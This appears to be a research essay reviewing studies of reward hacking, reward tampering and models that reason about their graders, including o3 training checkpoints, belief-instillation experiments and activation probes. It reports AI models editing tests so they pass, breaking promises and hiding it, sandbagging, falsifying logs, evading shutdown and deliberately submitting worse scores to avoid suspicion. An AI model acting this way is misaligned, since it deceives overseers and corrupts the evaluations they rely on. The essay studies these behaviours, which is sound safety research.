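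The models' preference for ignorant graders can't be explained by a habit of writing poems full of rewarded keywords. They seem to have learned something more general, perhaps to do whatever scores well. They may instead have learned to play the part of a cheat. GPT-4.1, the largest of the models, also produced fantasies about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down. An agent that wanted only reward would have no reason to want to rule, so playing a part explains the whole pattern better. The fine-tuning used demonstrations rather than rewards, so the result is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning would do by itself.

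In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, through documents or prompts, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its production models. The model learned to make the tests report success without solving the problems. Around the same time, it began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and sabotage research code.

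Corrupting a test report is reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, because it falsifies the information that reaches the reward function. This is the closest realistic training has come to meeting Turner's condition that the model influence the reward signal itself. But the model does not meet his other conditions. Researchers had told it about the cheats, and the training did not test whether it would choose a higher score over a correct program.

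The same team found that when the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model cheated just as readily but mostly did not misbehave in other ways. The rewards were the same, so if a desire for reward had caused the wider misbehaviour, changing the wording should have made little difference. The finding fits the idea that a model infers what kind of AI it is from what it is trained to do. Turner made the stricter prediction with this in mind. The idea also fits the experiment by Hu and colleagues described earlier, in which invented documents alone led a model to occasionally overwrite its scoring function.

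### Interference that earns less than the task

In several experiments from 2026, agents took a shortcut that earned less reward than doing the task would have. Turner's opponents, by contrast, usually assume that an agent wireheads because doing so earns the most reward.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned nine small games on a grid into text that language models could play. Researchers had designed the games in 2017 to study safety problems in simpler agents. In one of them, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The observed reward depends on how the tomatoes look and the hidden reward on how many have really been watered. Four models played it without any training on the game:

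| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps as consistent with the models exploiting the observations. But the prompts gave the models only the grid, their own symbol and the available moves, and didn't explain the goal, the rewards or the bucket. A model may therefore have walked into the bucket without knowing what the bucket did. All four models also got far less observed reward than was available, and an agent trying to deceive itself should have come much closer to the maximum.

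Another of the games shows that scores can be misleading. A tile in this game may shut the agent down, and a safe agent doesn't try to prevent this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it. Bad scores can also result from this kind of misunderstanding.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, though not on the tomato game. In a boat race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and gets reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. The trained models instead moved back and forth over a single arrow, which earned them an observed reward of about 22. Completing laps would have earned up to about 50.

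These models were gaming the specification, but they weren't getting the most reward they could from it. They had found a move that earned immediate reward, training had strengthened it, and they never tried a full lap. Giving more precise credit to individual steps, prompting the models to explore and rewarding more random behaviour did not help. Training had produced a habit that earned enough reward to keep them from trying alternatives, as Turner would expect.

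*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports the same pattern with real wireheading. It gave agents an internal signal resembling hunger, which rewarded them for having their needs met, and let them refill it directly. The total reward from this signal was capped, and in every setting checked, the agents would have done best by solving the task. Agents trained with PPO still wireheaded in both tasks, ending their episodes with their needs met but the task unsolved.

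This weakens the earlier suggestion that a cap on reward would remove the incentive to take the shortcut. A cap changes which policy is best, but a learner that finds the shortcut first may never discover the best policy. A modest penalty for resetting the signal worked better, and the agents went back to solving the task. Without the penalty, agents with the self-filling signal did worse at the task than agents with no such signal.

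These results support Turner's view that training reinforces whatever an agent happens to do and doesn't reliably make it seek the most reward, but they also show that this same process can lead an agent to wirehead. If the reward mechanism is easier to reach than the task is to solve, wireheading can be likely even where convergence theorems don't apply.

### How to read a low rate of tampering

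No published experiment described here meets Turner's conditions. How much that should reassure anyone depends on why tampering is rare. For a model to tamper, it must have access to the reward mechanism, recognise the opportunity and choose to take it:

rate of tampering = chance of access × chance of noticing × chance of choosing to tamper

In Denison and colleagues' final environment, the model always had access to its reward code. The tampering rate of 0.14% could come from a model that noticed the opportunity in half of the trials and took it in 0.28% of those, or from one that noticed it in 0.28% of trials and took it in half of those. The second model would be far more worrying, because a more capable version of it would notice more often. We can't distinguish the two from the overall rate, but the task led the model to look at the code, so it is less likely to have overlooked the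 chance.

In commercial training, lack of access is probably the main thing that keeps models from tampering with their reward. One researcher who discussed Turner's predictions thought it would be very hard for a model to stumble on a way to overwrite its reward in a well-built training system. If so, the absence of tampering there mostly reflects good engineering and is very weak evidence about what the models value.

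A model may leave its reward alone because safety training taught it to. Safety training can't explain every case, because the model that never tampered in 100,000 trials had been trained only to be helpful. Newer models go through much more safety training, and we usually have no version trained only to be helpful to compare them with.

The published evidence also lags behind the technology. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covers systems released up to mid-2025, which it describes as a generation behind the frontier. It calls the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", meaning that the studies suggest it happens but have serious limitations. It adds that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviours realistically. A convincing test of wireheading would have to give a capable model control over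 the reward used to train it.

A model that wanted reward above everything else, understood the code in front of it and expected to get away with an edit would have tampered in most trials. Anthropic's 2024 model rarely tampered, which is good evidence that it was not such a model. The low rate is much weaker evidence against a model with a mild interest in reward, or against a model that has no such interest yet but that training would push towards tampering after a few successes. It also leaves Turner's central question unanswered, because the model could both finish its assigned work and edit the reward function.

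## Whether trained language models act on beliefs about the grader

A model can seek reward without tampering with the reward mechanism. It can work out what the grader is likely to reward and do that, even if the user or the developer wanted something else. Researchers have found much more evidence of this than of tampering, but they disagree about the motive behind it.

The model that writes a date converter might want the score in the log, whatever the score was for. It might want the grader to judge its code correct. Or it might want to succeed at the task, and use what it knows about the grader to work out what success means, as a student might study old mark schemes to learn what an exam question requires. In each case the model would think hard about the twenty tests. But a model that wanted the score would have a reason to edit the log, and one that wanted approval would have a reason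 to fool the grader. A model that wanted success as it understood it would have little reason to do either.

### How reasoning about graders grew

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. In a study OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined part of o3's reinforcement learning. This part aimed to make the model more capable and came before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

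They were looking for "metagaming", which is reasoning about feedback and oversight that lie outside the story of the task. In a tabletop game, players metagame when they use knowledge that their characters couldn't have. A model metagames when someone asks it to fix a program and it reasons about which hidden tests will run afterwards. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the tests or doesn't decide whether it is in training, in an evaluation or working for a real user.

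A narrower measure is the share of samples in which the model writes that it is in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. On alignment evaluations, this share rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run, although the model never trained on such evaluations. On hard engineering tests, it stayed at zero. An automatic monitor of the chains of thought found that metagaming as a whole rose on both kinds of test. The model was therefore reasoning more about grading and oversight in general, not just recognizing alignment tests more often.

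Longer chains of thought don't explain the rise in metagaming. In one evaluation, the model records measurements that exceed a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid penalties. In this evaluation, metagaming increased steadily during training while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

The incentives in a task strongly affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In another evaluation, the model takes a quiz after learning that a score above some threshold will block its deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran a version in which a score below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. If this reasoning were just a verbal habit picked up in training, it would probably have increased in both.

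Later checkpoints also searched more often for the program that graded them, but their misbehaviour didn't increase along with their reasoning. In an evaluation where the model can lie to a safety board about its earlier answers to a survey, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended near where it began. The rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low throughout.

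This last finding fits poorly with the simplest version of the selection argument, in which thoughts about reward spread because they help a model cheat. These thoughts may instead have helped the model work out what an unclear task required, and so earn reward legitimately. Schoen and Nitishinskaya didn't vary the number of tasks, so their results don't test the prediction that more varied training favours reward-seeking.

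The chains of thought don't make clear what the model wanted. In one passage it wrote about maximising "final reward", wanting to "pass (complete tasks)" and caring only about its grade. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. It also increasingly used words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for things outside the scenario, and in the alignment evaluations it mentioned "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI". The researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice such terms, so an automatic count could easily miss some metagaming.

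OpenAI then gave the model further training, including safety training, before releasing it. The effect on metagaming varied widely between evaluations:

| Evaluation | Metagaming at the end of capabilities training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Doing badly on a quiz on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

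Misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% on the quiz and fell from 95.2% to 0.7% on the log. The improvement on the log could mean that the model learned to report honestly for good reasons, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet distinguish between these explanations.

Metagaming is common in artificial dilemmas but seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. These figures come from different models, so they can't be compared with each other or with the figures for o3.

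### A choice between an instruction and a hint

A model may reason about whether an elaborate dilemma is real. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test of the o3 checkpoints. The user asks for an even number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that odd numbers earn reward. The model can follow either the instruction or the hint.

The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, however the researchers worded the instructions. It ignored the hint when the field's name suggested something bad, such as "cost" or "loss", and over training it became more responsive to names like "score" and "grade", so it wasn't copying just any conspicuous label. When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning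 alone and then followed it.

A model that wanted to succeed could have taken the hint as a correction to the instruction. To test this, the researchers told the model that following the hint would be misaligned, and then also that they didn't want it to do so. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint. Simple confusion doesn't explain those cases well, but the model may not have taken the warning at face value. One of the researchers reports that it often talked itself into misaligned actions by reasoning that the developer wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. A model that reasons this way could still be trying to succeed, as it understands success.

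The researchers also warned the model that auditors would check some share of responses, or that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when it was almost certain to be caught. In its reasoning, it suggested that nobody would review so many responses and that the warning was a bluff. A model that mainly wanted human approval should have found these warnings more persuasive. Its behaviour fits better with a desire to satisfy the automatic grader it imagined. However, this test gave no reward, so the model could only act on its beliefs about one.

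### Changing a model's beliefs

Researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tried to measure how much a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behaviour (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). A model may act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, or may write about the grader at length and then ignore it. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed the grader rewards and measured how much its behaviour changed.

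Telling the model in a prompt would be cheaper, but a capable model might doubt the statement or recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the belief in with invented documents. For one of their comparisons, the method works like this:

1. They choose two styles of code that work equally well, such as building a list with a loop or with a "comprehension", which does the same job in one line.
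2. They describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards comprehensions. A language model turns the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and transcripts.
3. They create an equally large set of documents in which a rival authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops.
4. They train a copy of the model to predict the text of both sets.
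5. They train another copy on documents with the preferences swapped, so that the grader prefers loops and the leadership prefers comprehensions.
6. They give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

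grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the rival prefers loops − rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and the rival prefers comprehensions

For example, if the copies used comprehensions in 90% and 30% of their programs, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of about zero, however often it used comprehensions, because both copies would use them equally often. A model that followed the rival would have a negative gap.

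The rival is necessary because a model can infer one authority's preferences from another's. In early experiments with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, and used them because it reasoned that the leadership would want to respect EU law. Similarly, a model that cared only about its users might adopt the grader's style, assuming that users would like it too. This explanation fails when the documents give the grader and the users conflicting preferences.

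The documents describe what the authorities want but never how AI models respond, so they give the model no example of a grader-pleasing AI to copy. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues described earlier, the documents portrayed Claude as a reward hacker, so the model could simply have imitated that character.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They used three choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and a made-up EU regulation. Covering every pair of authorities in both directions took 36 training runs per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against each of the other three authorities. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more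 responsive to authority in general.

### When the grader rewards a broken promise

Using the quotation marks the grader prefers does no harm, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

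They then gave the model a programming task that it could complete only with a restricted editing tool. To get the administrator rights it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It could keep the promise and admit that it couldn't finish, or break the promise and complete the task. It broke the promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
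|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentage points can understate a change when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. For the coding styles, Højmark and colleagues therefore mostly report the gap in log-odds:

log-odds gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*b* / (1 − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two rates. For the promises, the gap is about 0.75 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one. This means the belief that the grader rewards finishing made the odds of breaking the promise about twice as high early in training and about 68 times as high later.

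The late checkpoint broke the promise at nearly the same rate before reading any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Apparently it had already been acting as if finishing was what mattered. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise. This is worrying because the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. But it also shows that a model of this kind can behave well if it believes that good behaviour earns reward.

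Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of lying well below where it had been. Højmark and colleagues suspect that thousands of documents about honesty and promises made honesty more prominent in the model's thinking, regardless of who the documents said wanted it. The individual percentages are therefore unreliable estimates of how often o3 would have lied. The gap between the two copies is more informative, because both were trained on documents that mention honesty equally often. The growth of that gap between checkpoints is more informative still, because both checkpoints were trained on the same documents.

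In a second evaluation, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

If the late checkpoint had wanted to succeed by the leadership's standards, it should have followed the leadership. In one transcript, it remembered that the leadership regarded lying as a failure, but it reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and fail an honest admission, so it made the promise, broke it and didn't tell the user. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript for its clarity. It suggests that the model wanted to pass, but that could mean different things, just as someone who wants to pass an exam may want the mark, the examiner's good opinion or the knowledge that they got the answers right.

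### Models with known loyalties

The test is useful only if a grader gap reflects whom a model is trying to please. To check this, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

On short Python tasks, the test identified all three versions correctly. The version trained to please the grader, for example, had a gap of 81 points against users when choosing between comprehensions and loops. On three other evaluations, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original model already favoured the grader and that the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. Its gap still moved towards users compared with the original model's, which suggests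 that a change in the gap is more reliable than its size.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, using reinforcement learning on programming problems. Redwood rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. This counts as reward tampering because the files determined the score.

After this training, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for the other model, Kimi K2.5. These figures are for one style choice, comprehensions or loops, on short tasks. One might have guessed at this difference before measuring the gaps, since Redwood also reported that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward hacking faster and reasoned about reward more explicitly. The other styles and evaluations mostly showed the same pattern, but Kimi's gaps on the promise-breaking task were smaller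 or negative. This may be because Kimi almost never used one of the styles on that task, which made the average very uncertain.

A model could learn to edit test files as a narrow habit, just as the litter-binning robot could learn a movement that happens to hit its button. But that wouldn't make the model respond to whether its grader likes comprehensions, so the larger gap suggests that gpt-oss-120b learned something general about satisfying graders. The gap doesn't show that the model came to want a high number, because editing the tests had always earned both the number and the grader's verdict of success.

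### How reliable is the rise?

The rise in the grader gap over o3's training varied widely between evaluations. Højmark and colleagues calculated the probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one. On the short Python tasks and the promise-breaking task, this probability was at least 99% against every rival. On a set of realistic programming exercises, it was between 60% and 81%. On a task that combined programming with ethical dilemmas, it was only 17% when the rival was users, so the gap there probably shrank. Ten further evaluations gave 30 comparisons with the grader, and the probability was above 95% in 20 of them.

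The weak result on realistic programming is some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward wherever it trains them hardest. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the models may have recalled the documents less often on those tasks. If so, the test may have missed reward-seeking that was there, and it can't distinguish a model that doesn't seek reward from one that didn't recall the documents.

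Memory could also explain part of the rise. Later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often, almost always citing the grader's preference. In the ten further evaluations, the share of samples with the longest reasoning that mentioned the documents rose from about 1% to 11%. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model correctly recalled somebody's preference. The grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%, but in those ten evaluations this kept at most 1.1% of the samples from the early checkpoint.

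Better memory for the grader's preferences may not count as an alternative explanation. A model preoccupied with graders will tend to recall facts about them, just as someone who cares a lot about money will remember what things cost, and that preoccupation is part of what the test is meant to detect. But a model can recall something easily without wanting it, and it could act on the grader's preference just because that was the only one it recalled.

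Other explanations fit the results less well. Later checkpoints were not much better at answering direct questions about the documents, and the gap also grew among samples with similar amounts of reasoning. When the researchers asked the checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for every authority, so there was no sign that it had come to distrust the grader's rivals in particular. But a model that had become a better programmer might follow the grader because graders are closely associated with code. The researchers have not yet tested this with a rival closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide.

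When Højmark and colleagues stated the preferences in the prompt, the rise disappeared. Both checkpoints favoured the grader, but the early one often did so more strongly. The late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which could account for some of this. It also metagamed more, and sometimes concluded that the stated conflict was a trap. Small changes in wording can reverse the results of such tests. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, favoured the grader by 40 points over users and by 19 points over the leadership. After the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden purpose, it favoured users over the grader by 5 points and the leadership over the grader by 9.

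Højmark and colleagues conclude that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't rank models by it. They have good reasons to distrust the prompts. But they prefer the documents partly because these ranked the models in the order they expected, with more reward-seeking later in training. That was the hypothesis they were testing, so it isn't independent evidence that the method works. They also had to adjust the training recipe and the documents many times before getting reliable results.

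Højmark and colleagues measured the growth of the grader gap in only one run of one model, before safety training. OpenAI reports that metagaming also increased in more recent runs, but a model can reason about graders without acting on its conclusions. The o3 checkpoints are well suited to studying the effects of reinforcement learning alone, but they are not public. Most of the tasks were also short. A model that works on a project for weeks might rely more on its knowledge of the grader, or might stop considering the grader at all.

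### What models represent without writing it down

Researchers can also look for beliefs about graders in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic describes such work in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models' abilities and safety tests.

Højmark and colleagues report that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. A monitor that reads activations also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it, including in its chain of thought.

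Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that in some training environments, the model was often aware of the grader without writing about it. This was especially common in programming environments where the grader was easy to exploit. Most of the time, the awareness seemed to be a passive belief that someone or something would grade the work, but in some cases the model seemed to act deliberately to satisfy the grader it imagined.

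The researchers found this awareness with a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. Such a tool can convincingly describe thoughts that aren't there, so they also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a particular pattern in the activations. The probes were more active in the transcripts that the tool had flagged. A third method, which is meant to break activations down into separate features, did not find grader awareness. Anthropic suggests the concept may be too complex to show up as a single feature.

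To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers used steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern of activations while the model is running. They identified patterns linked to grader awareness and steered the model away from them. The model then did less of what the researchers believed its graders encouraged, and it earned less reward, so its awareness of the grader had been helping it score.

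However, steering mostly reduced habits of style and presentation, some of which weren't clearly desirable. It didn't greatly increase misaligned behaviour. If Fable 5 had been behaving well only because it thought a grader was watching, suppressing that thought should have made it behave noticeably worse.

This contrasts with the o3 checkpoint that kept its promises mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Both results may be right, because Fable 5 was a different model at a different stage of training, and the methods differed. Højmark and colleagues reversed what the model believed about its grader, while Anthropic weakened the thought that there was a grader at all, perhaps only partly.

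Grader awareness also doesn't explain all the behaviour a model learns from training with a grader. Anthropic found that the patterns were less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training environments. But when it made training environments look more like ordinary use, some of the model's programming habits changed considerably while its grader awareness fell only modestly, if at all. Those habits must partly depend on something else, which fits Turner's view that rewards strengthen behaviour in particular situations.

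### The score, approval or success

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their test can't distinguish these motives, because either would lead the model to follow the grader. A model that only wanted approval could have the same grader gap as a schemer that wanted to protect its goals from retraining.

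In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, people disagreed about which of these the late o3 checkpoint was. One researcher who had studied o3 wrote that "we can't tell what it is". A commenter thought it must be close to a model that simply wants reward on the current episode, because it revealed its misalignment for almost no gain when it picked an odd number after the user asked for an even one. A schemer, or a model that wanted to influence how its developers deployed it, would have had strong reason to behave well. On this view, the toy environment works much like Mallen's honest test.

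The researcher replied that the checkpoint hadn't had safety training, so nothing had taught it that looking misaligned would have bad consequences. It could also have reasoned, probably correctly, that nobody would carry out expensive retraining over a wrong number. And, much as Mallen suggests, a schemer could have come to seek reward as a rule of thumb. The researcher doubted that this model was pursuing a long-term plan, since it wasn't capable enough, but worried that developers would see a model seeking reward and conclude that it couldn't be a schemer.

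The released o3 followed the hint less often, and the commenter took this as a sign that safety training had mostly worked for the right reasons. The researcher answered that o3 still reward hacked when people used it, and that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested.

Some models have given up part of their score to avoid attention. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model gained access to the correct answers without permission. According to Højmark and colleagues, it then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that wanted the highest possible score on that attempt, and expected to keep it, would have submitted the correct answers. This model behaved more as if it wanted to be believed. But it may also have expected a suspicious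 score to be cancelled, so that a slightly lower score was the best it could keep.

Other models have tried to find out how graders work. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about a hidden set of tests. METR also investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and concluded that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Knowing how the scorer works would help an agent whether it wanted the score, wanted approval or was unsure what would count as success.

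Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to separate these motives. Researchers could invent documents about a grader with a bug that gives blank answers full marks, even though everyone who reads those answers, including the grader's designers, considers them failures. A model would have a reason to submit blank answers if it wanted the score, but not if it wanted approval or success. Other documents could describe a grader that sincerely approves of programs that don't work, which would distinguish a model that wants approval from one that wants working programs. Even a model that always submitted blank answers would not meet Turner's conditions, which also require tampering.
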